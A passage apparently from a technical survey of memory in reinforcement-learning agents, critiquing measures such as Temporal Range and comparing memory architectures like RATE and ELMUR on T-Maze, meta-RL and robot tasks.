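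The test is unusually easy for memory because the zeros do little to overwrite the bit. Wang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents with frozen networks failed at counting tasks, which require the memory to change as new events arrive. If a trained network clearly outscores its frozen version, this suggests that learning what to store contributed to the score.

### Measuring how far back a policy looks

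The methods so far change the task or the agent and compare scores. Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, instead examine a trained policy directly. They calculate how much a small change in an earlier observation $x_t$ would alter a later output $y_s$, such as the scores the policy gives to its possible actions. These sensitivities are derivatives, which standard software can compute. For a window of $T$ steps, each observation gets a weight equal to its average effect on all later outputs:

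$$w_t = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{s=t+1}^{T}\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_s}{\partial x_t}\right\rVert$$

Temporal Range is the average distance of the observations from the end of the window, using these weights:

$$\hat{\rho}_T = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,(T-t)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t}$$

If the policy produces a single output at the end that copies the observation from $k$ steps earlier, only that observation has any weight, and the formula gives exactly $k$.

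The researchers tested the measure on Copy-$k$, where the agent has to repeat the observation from $k$ steps ago, and on versions of CartPole, where it balances a pole. They trained three recurrent networks (a GRU, an LSTM and LEM) and a state-space model called LinOSS. The measured range generally rose with $k$, but it was often far from the true value. For example, the GRU scored 0.98 out of 1 on Copy-1, but its Temporal Range was 8.4 steps rather than 1.

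The formula itself explains much of this. In the actual task the agent copies at every step, so nearly every observation affects one later output. The formula measures the distance from each observation to the end of the window, even if the output it affected came much sooner. For an agent that copies perfectly and uses nothing else, the result is

$$\hat{\rho}_T = \frac{T-k}{\frac{1}{k}+\frac{1}{k+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{T-1}}.$$

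The window in the experiments was 32 steps, which gives the following values for a perfect copier.

| True delay $k$ | Perfect copier, by the formula | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 7.9 | 17.3 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 10.5 | 17.3 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 18.4 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 16.7 |

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also tried using the largest effect on any later output instead of the average. For $k = 1$, a perfect copier would then score exactly 16, and the four networks scored between 15.5 and 16.0. Weighting each derivative by $s - t$, the distance to the output it affects, would give the true $k$ in both cases.

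In ordinary CartPole, the current observation is nearly sufficient for the task. The GRU had a range of 1.9 steps, and the other three networks had ranges of 9.6 to 12.4. The researchers conclude that LEM and the LSTM rely on a longer history than the task requires. But a policy that used only the previous observation could have a range of 7.7 steps, so these results are weak evidence of a ten-step memory.

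Their window ablations are more informative. At every step they rebuilt the hidden state from only the last $m$ observations and checked whether the agent still performed well. On Copy-10, a larger LEM network scored 0.98 with a window of 18 observations, based on the measured range, and 0.05 with half that range, or 9 observations. The task requires 11, counting the current one, so the shorter window no longer included the answer. But an agent used to a full history may do badly with a short one simply because the situation is unfamiliar.

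Gradient-based measures also have more general problems. A derivative describes the effect of a very small change. If an agent is almost certain to turn up, a slight change to the cue may barely alter its action probabilities, even though replacing the cue would reverse its choice. When a policy isn't differentiable, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues train a LEM network on the same task and measure that network instead, so the result is the range of a different agent.

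A large derivative also doesn't necessarily mean that the memory is useful. Wang and colleagues calculated similar gradients for their POPGym Arcade agents' predictions of future reward. In the fully observable tasks, these predictions should depend only on the current state, but the first two-thirds of the episode had a substantial influence for every memory design and task. This dependence on the past was real but harmful, since noise added to a single earlier image could change the agent's decisions long afterwards.

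Tessera and colleagues measure influence without gradients. They estimate how much the history $H$ reveals about the action $A$ once the current observation $O$ is known, as a share of the remaining uncertainty about the action:

$$\frac{I(H;A\mid O)}{\mathcal{H}(A\mid O)}$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An agent that always follows the cue in the corridor would get 1, because only the turn is uncertain given the observation, and the history determines the turn. It would get 1 for a corridor of any length, so the measure detects whether the history influences the agent's actions but not how far back that influence reaches. The size of the number also doesn't show how much memory helps. In one of their tasks, the history accounted for only about 6% of the uncertainty, but agents with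 memory still reliably earned more reward than agents without it.

### Applying these tests to a trial of many episodes

An agent may fail a trial because it forgot what it found or because it never looked. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a language model to act in a small gridworld where the goal and hazards stayed the same for 30 episodes on average. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an oracle scores 1, the agent scored 0.67 with a context of 1,024 tokens, 0.12 with 256 and about 0 with 64. They conclude that exploration disappears without enough memory. An agent that will have forgotten the goal's location by the next episode has little reason to search for a better route now. But a shorter context also makes recall worse, and the score combines the two effects.

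An experimenter who applies the procedure of Cherepanov and colleagues here first has to count steps across resets. Under their scheme, a trial made of fully observable episodes has a horizon of 1 and falls outside the test of long- and short-term memory, although the agent has to remember the task between episodes. The horizon also depends on the agent's actions, which determine when it finds the goal and how often it sees the goal again, so the experimenter has to measure the horizon from a record of each trial. A cleaner test would keep the agent's exploration from affecting the result by giving every agent the same recorded first episode, in which the goal appears once, and then comparing different values of $K$ on the first decision that depends on the goal.

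The lower baseline should also be an agent that keeps its memory during an episode and loses it at each reset. A completely memoryless agent is too weak a baseline because it lacks memory within episodes as well. In the corridor without a cue, the averages given earlier add up to 5 points over ten episodes for the agent that resets, 9.5 for one that remembers earlier outcomes, and 10 for one that knows the correct arm from the start. Memory across episodes can therefore add 4.5 points, and an agent that has to find the correct arm will lose the remaining half point on average. Comparing a score only with random play and an oracle, as in the gridworld, can't separate the gain from memory across episodes from this unavoidable loss.

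In larger tasks, even two agents with perfect records may explore differently, so giving agents the same recorded exploration would again make the comparison fairer. However, this would not test the memory that exploration itself requires. Najar and colleagues tested agents in mazes with a reward only at the goal and plotted the agents' paths over ten episodes. Their own agent searched new regions in later episodes and repeated fewer of its earlier paths. Searching this way earns no reward until the agent finds the goal, so a test should also count how often the agent returns to places it has already searched.

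Temporal Range would need derivatives that pass through the resets, and a separate result for each earlier episode. A single average would be misleading. If 90% of the influence came from five steps ago and 10% from 1,000 steps ago, the average would be 104.5 steps, even though no influence came from that distance. The derivatives also hold the rest of the history fixed, so they leave out how an early observation changed where the agent went next. Researchers could also replace the agent's memory of the first episode with one from a task where the goal is elsewhere, and see whether the agent goes to the new location. This intervention doesn't require derivatives, so it would also work for an agent that keeps its memory as text.

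## What meta-learning asks of memory

A score from a long trial is easier to interpret if we know what an ideal learner would have to remember. Bayesian reinforcement learning describes such a learner. The learner starts each trial with a probability for every task it might face, updates these probabilities at every step, and accounts for the remaining uncertainty when it acts. In the corridor without a cue, it gives each arm a probability of one half, and a single visit to either arm resolves the uncertainty.

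### A belief over tasks

Let $M$ stand for a possible task and $b_t(M)$ for its probability after $t$ steps. When the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, then sees the next state and receives a reward, Bayes' rule gives

$$b_{t+1}(M) \propto b_t(M)\,P(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, M).$$

The sign $\propto$ means the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. This is the POMDP belief update introduced earlier, with the task as the hidden state. Because the task stays fixed for the whole trial, the agent only has to reweight the possible tasks.

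Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, build on a formulation called the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which treats the visible state and the belief together as one larger state, the hyper-state. The best achievable value from a hyper-state satisfies

$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V^*(s',b')\right],$$

where $s'$ and $b'$ are the next state and belief, and the expectation covers all the tasks that the agent still considers possible. An action can be worth taking because it earns a reward now, or because it leads to a belief $b'$ that allows better choices later. The ideal learner therefore needs no separate bonus for curiosity. It explores only as far as this raises its expected reward within the horizon, which for a trial of $N$ episodes of $H$ steps is $N \times H$ steps.

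*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) uses a bandit problem in which the agent can give up immediate reward for information. One of ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. An eleventh arm, the "oracle", gives a tenth of the winning arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the winner. With one pull left, the oracle is a poor choice because it gives 0.55 on average, while a random ordinary arm gives 1.4. With two pulls left, an agent that starts with the oracle collects 5.55 on average. Without the oracle, the best strategy is to try one arm and switch if it loses, which collects 3.2 on average.

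Pulling the oracle is useless if the agent forgets the answer. Kuo and colleagues found that RL² learned to pull the oracle first but did not use the answer consistently. Storing one of ten possible answers takes only 3.3 bits, so lack of memory capacity is an unlikely explanation. They then trained a matching network to predict upcoming observations and rewards, and a separate policy network chose actions from that network's summary. This agent learned the optimal policy. Training on reward alone had apparently not taught RL² to represent the answer in a usable form.

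Good memory doesn't guarantee good exploration either. In a 5×5 grid with a hidden goal, Zintgraf and colleagues compared the ideal learner with posterior sampling, a common shortcut. Posterior sampling keeps the same belief about where the goal is, but it picks one possible cell at random, walks straight there, and picks another if the goal is elsewhere. It often crosses cells that it has already ruled out. From the second episode on, the ideal learner matched an agent that already knew the goal. Posterior sampling needed six episodes because it made worse use of the same information.

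Computing the ideal policy exactly is feasible only in very small problems. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey of the field, gives the number of reachable hyper-states after $t$ steps as $|S|^t$ in a world where any of $|S|$ states can follow any other. With 64 states, there are more than $10^{18}$ reachable hyper-states after ten steps. Meta-RL instead trains a network to approximate the ideal policy.

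### How much the agent has to store

A belief can cover infinitely many tasks, since an arm's probability of winning could be anything between 0 and 1. The agent can store a sufficient statistic instead of the belief itself. This is a summary that leads to the same belief as the full history. For a bandit with independent win-or-lose arms, the numbers of wins and losses on each arm are enough, as Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*.

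The counts can ignore the order of events because the belief is a product, with one factor for each step:

$$b_t(M) \propto p(M)\prod_{k=0}^{t-1} P(s_{k+1}, r_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k, M).$$

Rearranging the factors doesn't change the result. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2024) use this property in *SplAgger* to design memories that combine the steps into a summary with an operation such as an average or a maximum. Updating the summary takes the same amount of computation at every step, however long the trial becomes.

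The size of the summary depends heavily on what the agent doesn't know:

| What is unknown | What the agent can store | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Which way to turn in a T-Maze | the cue | 1 bit |
| Which of 64 cells holds the goal | the cell, once found | 6 bits |
| How often each of ten arms pays off | wins and losses for each arm | 20 counts |
| Where 5 actions lead from each of 64 states | how often each action in each state led to each next state | up to 20,480 counts |

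The 6 bits for the goal are enough only once the agent has found it. During the search, the agent has to know which cells it has ruled out, which takes 64 bits if it marks each cell separately. An agent that always searches in the same order needs much less memory, because it can work out which cells it has searched from how many it has searched. The 64 stages of the search and the 64 possible goal locations make 128 states, which fit in 7 bits.

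Suppose the agent makes 500 pulls on the bandit. Each count then fits in 9 bits, and the counts together take 180 bits. A full record of which arm the agent pulled each time and whether it won would take about 2,161 bits. The agent can therefore keep only the counts and discard most of the history without making any decision worse.

The last row describes an agent that knows nothing about how its world works. For each state $s$, action $a$ and next state $s'$, it keeps a count $\phi_{s,a,s'}$, which starts at a value that reflects its prior belief. Every step adds 1 to one of the counts, and the estimated probability of reaching $s'$ is

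$$\frac{\phi_{s,a,s'}}{\sum_{s''}\phi_{s,a,s''}}.$$

A table of transition counts for 64 states and 5 actions has $64 \times 5 \times 64 = 20{,}480$ entries, 80 times as many numbers as the agents in the 2023 POPGym comparison could carry. *Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration* (2009) shows that such a table is a sufficient statistic if the transition probabilities for each state-action pair are independent of those for every other pair. Under that assumption, the agent can't use what it learns in one state to predict transitions in the others.

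Real environments usually have structure that reduces how much the agent must remember. If the 64 states are cells in a grid and every action either moves the agent to one of four neighbours or leaves it in place, 1,600 counts are enough. If each action also always has the same result in a given state, the agent needs to remember only one outcome for each of the 320 pairs of state and action. Training can build such regularities into the weights, so the memory state needs to hold only what differs between tasks.

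The length of the trial also limits how much an agent has to store. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) uses random worlds with 10 states and 5 actions, where the transitions and average rewards are unknown. A full summary has 500 transition counts and 50 reward totals. But each episode has only 10 steps, so a trial of ten episodes can change at most 100 of the transition counts.

### What trained agents actually store

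Mikulik and colleagues tested whether meta-trained agents keep these minimal summaries. They trained LSTM agents on two-armed bandits, with 20 pulls per task, and on simple prediction problems. The agents behaved almost exactly like ideal learners. The researchers then trained separate networks to translate each agent's memory state into the ideal learner's summary and back again, and checked whether the translated states were accurate and led to equally good outputs. The errors were low in almost all cases, and the researchers concluded that the meta-trained agents and the ideal learners perform similar computations.

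Kuo and colleagues repeated the comparison and reached a less favourable conclusion. Even after training, they could not accurately translate the ideal summary into the state of the recurrent layer, probably because many memory states correspond to the same summary. A win followed by a loss gives the same counts as a loss followed by a win, but a recurrent network may end up in a different state each time, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell which. The agent has stored enough information, but also unnecessary details such as the order of wins and losses.

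Successful translation in the other direction, from the agent's memory to the ideal summary, shows that the information is present but is weak evidence that the agent has learned to organise it. A powerful enough translator can extract the counts even from a jumbled record. Kuo and colleagues recovered the ideal summary fairly well from an untrained recurrent layer, which is consistent with the success of the frozen networks described earlier.

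The extra details may make it harder for the agent to adapt to new conditions. Kuo and colleagues tested this with the Tiger problem, where one of two doors hides a tiger and the agent can give up some reward to listen before it chooses. They trained agents with 70% accurate listening and tested them at 80%. The agent trained to predict scored −15.94 on average, close to the optimum, and RL² scored −25.56. The two agents also differed in how they were trained, so the result doesn't prove that the tidier memory caused the improvement.

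In that version of the problem, the tiger could move between steps, so order mattered because a recent sound was better evidence of the tiger's position than an old one. Order also matters when the agent can't see its full situation within an episode. When Beck and colleagues hid the agent's position in a navigation task called the Planning Game, a recurrent network learned to search for the goal, but an agent with a memory that ignored order did not.

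Order can also help an agent learn a task whose ideal solution doesn't depend on order. In the ordinary Planning Game, the agent sees its position, and the recurrent network improved faster at first. It began with a crude strategy of searching every location again after each goal, which requires knowing how far the current search has got. This strategy was worse than the ideal one but easier to learn, and learning it first helped the network improve further. A network that is still learning therefore sometimes needs to store more than the minimum an ideal learner needs.

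### Long trials and long memories

In PointMaze, the maze test that Najar and colleagues used, a trial has ten episodes of up to 500 steps each in a 7×7 maze, with the same layout, start and goal throughout. What the agent sees on the first step can therefore still matter up to 4,999 steps later. A transformer with a 500-step window could hold any single episode, but by the last step of a full-length trial it would have lost the nine earlier ones.

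Few dependencies will come close to that maximum. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, so a trial lasts 5,000 steps only if the agent fails in every episode. Najar and colleagues report that their agent averages about 195 steps per episode, or about 1,950 per trial.

The delay also depends on what the agent has to remember. As in the corridor without a cue, the delay for the goal restarts each time the agent returns to it. But if the agent remembers a dead end, or any other place worth avoiding, and stays away, the correlation horizon keeps growing until the end of the trial. An agent with a poor memory keeps entering the same dead end and refreshes its memory each time, so its dependencies are shorter.

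Other long trials need almost no long-term memory. In HalfCheetahVel, a simulated robot has to run at an unknown target speed between 0 and 2. Najar and colleagues test agents on 25 episodes of 100 steps, or 2,500 steps in all. If the reward at each step is $-|v - v^*|$, where $v$ is the robot's speed and $v^*$ the target, a robot that is standing still receives $-v^*$, which reveals the target immediately. An agent that forgets the target can work it out again from any two later steps at different speeds, so it never needs to remember more than the last few steps.

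Zintgraf and colleagues found that RL² and their own agent could adapt within the first episode on this task and three similar ones. Two of these required the agent to learn only whether to run forwards or backwards, which is one bit of information. Beck and colleagues also say that the standard locomotion tests they used make "no great demands on memory". Good results on such tests show that an agent can identify a task quickly, but provide little evidence that it can remember anything from one episode to the next.

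An experiment by Najar and colleagues illustrates the difference. They switched off the updates to their agent's memory within each episode but kept its summaries of earlier episodes. Performance dropped sharply on PointMaze. It changed little on ML10, a set of robot-arm tasks where the agent can see the goal and mainly has to recognise what kind of task it has been given. In another robot-arm task, where the goal was hidden, switching off the updates greatly reduced success in the first episode, and the agent had still not caught up after 25 episodes. The effect depended on whether the agent had to gather evidence gradually, even when every trial contained many episodes.

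### Facts, skills and the reset

Memory that lasts from one episode to the next has no agreed name. Cherepanov and colleagues borrow two terms from neuroscience, where declarative memory holds facts and events a person can consciously recall, and procedural memory holds skills such as riding a bike. They apply the terms to agents by multiplying the number of environments by the number of episodes in each. The memory is declarative if the product is 1 and procedural if it is greater than 1. They associate declarative memory with knowledge, such as the locations of objects, and procedural memory with skills, meaning policies the agent reuses.

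Their definition makes more sense if it counts the episodes across which the agent carries information. Taken literally, it counts training environments and episodes, which would make nearly every trained agent's memory procedural, because agents need many episodes to learn even the T-Maze.

However, this reading gives an odd result in PointMaze. If an agent finds the goal in one episode and goes straight to it in the next, the information has crossed a reset, so the memory counts as procedural. But the agent appears to remember the location of an object, which is one of the researchers' own examples of declarative knowledge.

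Cherepanov and colleagues allow for declarative memory inside a trial if its episodes are partially observable. This covers a cue that the agent sees and uses within one episode, but not a goal that it found in an earlier one. If each episode is fully observable, they classify the trial as requiring only skill transfer.

The classification also depends on whether the program marks the ends of episodes. If it moves the agent back to the start without marking an end, the whole trial becomes one long episode, and remembering the goal is classified as declarative memory. Yet the agent could store the same information in the same network and take the same actions as before.

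Cherepanov and colleagues separate the two cases because some researchers have claimed long-term memory for agents that they tested only on meta-RL tasks with fully observable episodes. Such tests don't show whether an agent can recall a cue within an episode. Counting environments and episodes is also easier than judging what a network has stored, and Cherepanov and colleagues say they don't aim to reproduce the full complexity of human memory.

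The problem is that their procedural category combines the slow and fast learning of RL². The weights usually hold a skill, such as a good way to search mazes, while the memory state often holds a fact, such as the location of the goal in the current maze.

The memory state can also hold something closer to a skill. In one of the tasks used by Zintgraf and colleagues, the physical properties of a walking robot vary between trials, so the agent has to learn how the current body responds to its actions. Even in PointMaze, an agent that goes straight to the goal may have stored a sequence of moves rather than the goal's location, because every episode of a trial begins in the same place. Moving the start between episodes would help distinguish the two, since an agent that remembers the location could find a new path, while one that only repeats its earlier moves would end up in the wrong place.

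## Tests with a long delay between a cue and its use

A trial of many episodes tests memory in several ways at once, and its delays depend on what the agent does. To study delay alone, researchers usually use a single episode with one cue. The T-Maze is the standard choice because everything about it except the delay is easy. The agent has to remember one bit, which it sees once and needs $L+1$ steps later, counting as before. An agent that reaches the junction and turns the wrong way has either lost the cue or never learned to use it.

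### Variants of the T-Maze

Corridor length varies greatly between experiments. *Decision Titan* (2026) makes its agents wait five steps and gives them a window of five, so the cue is just out of reach at the turn. *Memo* uses a corridor of 2,000 steps, and the longest ELMUR test has a million. All of these can test long-term memory, because the cue has left the window, but the short corridors provide little evidence of how well the memory lasts.

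In a plain corridor, the observations barely change after the first step, so they do little to disturb the memory. *Explain My Surprise* (Sorokin, Buzun and colleagues, 2022) uses a noisy version like the one described earlier, where every observation includes a random 1 or −1. This tests whether the memory can hold the cue while irrelevant input keeps arriving. The test is mild because the noise has its own channel, which the network can learn to ignore. POPGym's Repeat First is harder because the agent must keep reporting the first value it saw while ignoring later values drawn from the same set.

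Other versions change the cue. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) uses $R$ possible cues, so the agent has to carry $\log_2 R$ bits down the corridor. This became harder to learn as the number of bits and the distance increased. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) joins corridors in a chain, where each new cue replaces the last.

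### Corridors longer than in training

An agent whose memory fades slightly at every step can still pass a test at the corridor length it trained on if enough of the cue remains at the junction, but testing it in longer corridors reveals the fading.

In *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory*, Cherepanov, Staroverov and colleagues (2023) ran this test on RATE, a transformer that reads an episode in segments and passes a few memory vectors from each segment to the next. RATE places one copy of these vectors before the segment, where every step can read them, and another after it, where they can take in information from the segment. The vectors therefore change after every segment, even when there is nothing new to store, so the cue can gradually be lost.

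RATE has a "memory retention valve" to slow the loss of information from memory. The valve is an attention operation in which the old memory vectors are the queries and the updated ones supply the content, so what was already in memory influences what the agent keeps. The researchers trained several versions on episodes of 150 steps and tested them on longer ones. Guessing gives a success rate of 0.50.

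| How the agent filters its memory updates | 150 steps | 360 steps | 600 steps | 900 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No valve | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Old vectors query the updated ones (RATE) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Updated vectors query the old ones | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| GRU | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| LSTM | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

At 150 steps, the agent without a valve looked as good as RATE. At 900 it was not far above chance.

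Cherepanov and colleagues also prove that, with the valve, at least a fraction $1-\sqrt{2(1-\alpha/m)}$ of the memory survives each update, where $m$ is the number of memory vectors and $\alpha$, which is at most 1, measures how closely the updated content lines up with the old. But with two or more vectors this fraction is never above zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing in that case, and the support for the valve comes from the experiment.

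After training on episodes of up to 900 steps, RATE still performed well on episodes of 9,600. In a separate test with 30-step segments, when random noise replaced its memory vectors, the agent still walked to the junction, but its success rate fell to 50%. The vectors evidently carried the cue, while the weights held the skill of walking down the corridor.

### ViZDoom-Two-Colors

ViZDoom-Two-Colors keeps the one-bit cue and adds images, movement and a long series of decisions. The agent is in a 3D room where acid constantly drains its health. A column is either red or green. Items of the same colour restore health and earn a reward, and items of the other colour harm the agent.

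Sorokin and colleagues adapted the task from an earlier one in which the column stayed in place. In preliminary experiments, an agent without memory had learned to keep the column in sight, even when walls blocked much of the view, so they made the column vanish after 45 steps. They also did not show the agent its health or rewards, because either would reveal whether the last item had been the right colour.

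In the RATE paper's version, an episode lasts up to 2,100 steps. The agent starts with 100 points of health and loses 10/32 of a point per step, so it dies after 320 steps if it collects nothing. Each correct item restores 25 points, enough for another 80 steps.

An average score can be misleading here, because an agent that always collects green items will do well in half the episodes. A Decision Transformer with a 90-step window scored 42.3 when the column was green and 7.2 when it was red. It scored 57.2 and 55.3 when it received the colour as an extra input throughout the episode. RATE scored 44.7 and 38.2 without this input. Averaged over both colours, the three scores were 24.8, 56.5 and 41.5, so RATE's memory provided slightly more than half of the improvement that the Decision Transformer got from receiving the colour.

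This task is less certain to impose a long delay than the T-Maze, because the agent can infer the colour from the items it has been collecting. In the experiments of Sorokin and colleagues, a transformer with an attention span of 100 steps survived all 1,050 steps of their version, although the column was beyond that span from about step 145. It may have been matching the items it had recently collected. RATE's developers argue that this strategy is unstable, because one wrong item puts the wrong colour into the attention span and the agent may then collect more of that colour. An agent that rarely makes this mistake could still survive for a long time.

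A later comparison by the same group also suggests that the task separates memory designs less sharply than a long corridor does. RATE scored 59.2, ELMUR 55.3 and an LSTM trained by imitation 52.2, while the Decision Transformer scored 31.5. Cherepanov and colleagues say ELMUR matches RATE within statistical uncertainty, but the gap is about 2.6 standard errors, so RATE was probably better.

### How ELMUR reads and writes

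ELMUR (ICLR 2026) also divides an episode into segments, but after each segment it updates only one memory slot per layer, whereas RATE updates its whole memory.

During a segment, each step reads the slots by attention. The step supplies a query $q$, each slot supplies a key $k$ of length $d$, and the score for a slot is

$$\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}} + b.$$

The first term measures how well the slot's content matches the query. The second, $b$, is a learned number that depends on how long ago the slot last changed, which lets the agent distinguish recent entries from old ones. Slots with higher scores contribute more of their content to the agent's representation of the current step.

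At the end of the segment, the roles are reversed, so each slot supplies a query and the steps of the segment supply the content. ELMUR adds the result to what the slot already held and passes the sum through a small network to get the proposed new content. It then applies the replacement rule introduced earlier, which fills an empty slot or, if there is none, blends the proposal with weight $\lambda$ into the least recently updated slot.

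This is called a "least recently used" rule, but only writing counts as use, so a slot that the agent reads at every step still comes up for overwriting in turn.

### The half-life of a stored cue

After $k$ overwrites, the original content of a slot has weight $(1-\lambda)^k$. Setting this equal to one half and taking logarithms gives the number of overwrites it takes to lose half of it:

$$k = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-\lambda)}.$$

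ELMUR overwrites one slot per segment, and a segment has $L$ steps. (Here $L$ is the length of a segment, no longer that of the corridor.) With $M$ slots taking turns, each slot therefore changes once every $ML$ steps. Multiplying $k$ by this interval converts the half-life from overwrites to steps:

$$H_{0.5} = \frac{M L \ln 2}{-\ln(1-\lambda)}.$$

For $M = 10$, $L = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, half the content is gone after 6.58 overwrites. Each slot is overwritten every 100 steps, so the half-life is about 658 steps. Halving $\lambda$ to 0.05 would roughly double it.

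A slot can also hold a cue indefinitely if nothing overwrites it. This happens when the episode has no more segments than there are slots. It also happens when $\lambda = 0$, because a full slot then never changes, so the contents of the first $M$ segments would stay in memory and the agent could store nothing afterwards. This setting would be ideal for a T-Maze, where the only useful fact arrives in the first segment.

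### One million steps

Cherepanov and colleagues trained ELMUR on T-Mazes with three segments of ten steps each, then tested it in longer corridors without enlarging the window. It succeeded in 100% of episodes at every length up to one million steps, which is 100,000 times its window. In a second experiment, they trained agents at seven lengths from 9 to 900 steps, tested each at eleven lengths from 9 to 9,600, and found a 100% success rate for every combination.

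The protected slot does not explain this. The settings listed for the T-Maze are $M = 2$, $L = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, which give a half-life of only about 270 steps. A million steps contain 100,000 segments, so each of the two slots is overwritten about 50,000 times. By the formula, the original content would then have a weight of about $10^{-1114}$.

The formula, however, tracks only the original vector. Each proposal starts from the slot's current contents, so it can also contain the cue, and blending it in then renews the cue. Cherepanov and colleagues call their estimate a conservative lower bound and note that memory often lasts much longer in practice.

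To last this long, the renewal has to be almost perfect. If each overwrite lost just 0.01% of the cue, less than 1% would be left after 50,000. A more plausible explanation is that the memory works like a switch, with two stable states that correct small errors. Wang and colleagues give an example of such a memory in a GRU with hand-picked weights, where one of the stored numbers follows the rule

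$$w_t = \tfrac{1}{2}w_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(2w_{t-1}).$$

Any positive starting value moves towards about 0.96, and any negative one towards about −0.96. A small disturbance dies out within a few steps, so the sign of $w$ can store one bit forever. But in the linear recurrent unit, every stored value shrinks by a fixed factor at each step. To still have half its size after a million steps, a value can lose only about 0.00007% per step.

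It is not known whether ELMUR's slots work like a switch in the T-Maze. The published maps of slot updates come from a robot task with three colours, where the agent wrote to three slots in turn and never went back to an earlier one.

Training can't have directly taught the agent to preserve the cue through overwrites either, because with two slots and three segments, neither slot was due to be overwritten before the turn. ELMUR also stops error signals at the boundary between segments, so the error signal from a wrong turn could not correct the weights that had written the cue to memory. It could only improve how the agent read the slots and processed each step.

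*Streaming Recurrent Memory* (Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood, 2026) describes a memory in which fixed random projections determine how each input is stored, and training mainly adjusts how the agent reads it. An agent with this memory achieved near-perfect success in a T-Maze where it had to retrieve the value paired with a key.

Nobody seems to have run a test longer than a million steps since. There is little reason to lengthen the same corridor, because a memory that has settled into a stable state should pass at almost any length, and a longer test would mostly use more computing time.

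### The same model with three, five and nine colours

ELMUR does much worse on some tasks with very short delays. In the RememberColor tasks of MIKASA-Robo, the robot sees a coloured cube and has to pick the same colour a few steps later. The table compares ELMUR with RATE and *μVLA* (2026), which adds 64 memory vectors to a large pretrained robot model. The last column shows results for a version of that model that has no recurrent memory but receives the episode's first image again at every step.

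| Number of colours | Random choice | RATE | ELMUR | μVLA, best setting | First image always visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

With five colours, ELMUR did no better than a robot that picks a cube at random. With nine, it did about twice as well as chance but still failed in more than three quarters of episodes.

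The delay can't explain why ELMUR does poorly with five colours, because the cubes appear at step 10 and its segments in this task are 20 steps long, so the original colour is still in its window when the robot first has to choose. A lack of space is also unlikely to be the cause, since one of five colours takes only 2.3 bits and the agent had 256 slots per layer. With three colours, Cherepanov and colleagues trained a separate network to read the colour from the slots, and it was almost always right by the time of the choice. They didn't do this with five colours, so it is unclear whether the agent then fails to store the colour or stores it and fails to act on it.

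Part of the difficulty is probably perception and motor control. μVLA starts from a model with extensive training on robot data, and in its best setting it almost solved the five-colour task. With nine colours, the agent that could always see the first image succeeded in only 47% of episodes, so most of the remaining failures have little to do with memory. The μVLA models were trained on five colours and only tested on nine. They also used a version of the benchmark adapted to such models, so the comparison with ELMUR is rough.

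μVLA's strengths are almost the reverse of ELMUR's. The experimenters trained it with phases of one to five steps (seeing the cube, waiting and choosing), and it succeeded in 93% of episodes with phases of three steps. With phases of 20 steps, it had lost about three quarters of its recall. A model can therefore remember one of five colours and lose it within a few dozen steps, while another keeps one of two cues for a million steps and fails with five colours.

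Overwriting also reduced accuracy more in the robot task than in the T-Maze corridor. With three colours, ELMUR was nearly perfect when it had at least as many slots as the episode had segments. With fewer slots, its accuracy dropped sharply and depended heavily on $\lambda$ and other settings. Its success after 50,000 overwrites in the T-Maze therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will preserve a memory when the observations are images.

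ELMUR still improved on earlier methods overall. Its average success rate across all 32 MIKASA-Robo tasks was 29%, against 17% for RATE (totals of 9.24 and 5.42). Every method in the comparison, including ELMUR, scored zero on all nine tasks that involve remembering several colours.

In POPGym, ELMUR scored 0.99 on the hard level of Repeat First, compared with 0.10 for RATE and −0.50 for the imitation-trained LSTM. This is good evidence that it can remember a single value despite distracting input of the same kind. Its score of −0.46 on hard Repeat Previous is harder to interpret, because it learned by copying an expert that scored −0.48.

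### Learning that the cue matters

Copying also made the T-Maze easier for ELMUR, which learned from 6,000 successful runs by a program that knew the correct turn. Each run showed what to do at the junction, so the agent only had to learn which earlier observation predicted the correct turn. An agent that learns from rewards has to try both turns and work out that the outcome depended on something it saw at the start.

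Sorokin and colleagues trained agents in this harder way. In corridors of at least 1,000 steps, none of the standard recurrent agents they tested learned the task. Their method, MemUP, looks for moments when the current observation predicts the reward poorly, then trains the memory to predict the reward at those moments. In the T-Maze, that moment is the turn. An agent with this memory learned the task when trained and tested in corridors of the same length, up to 20,000 steps.

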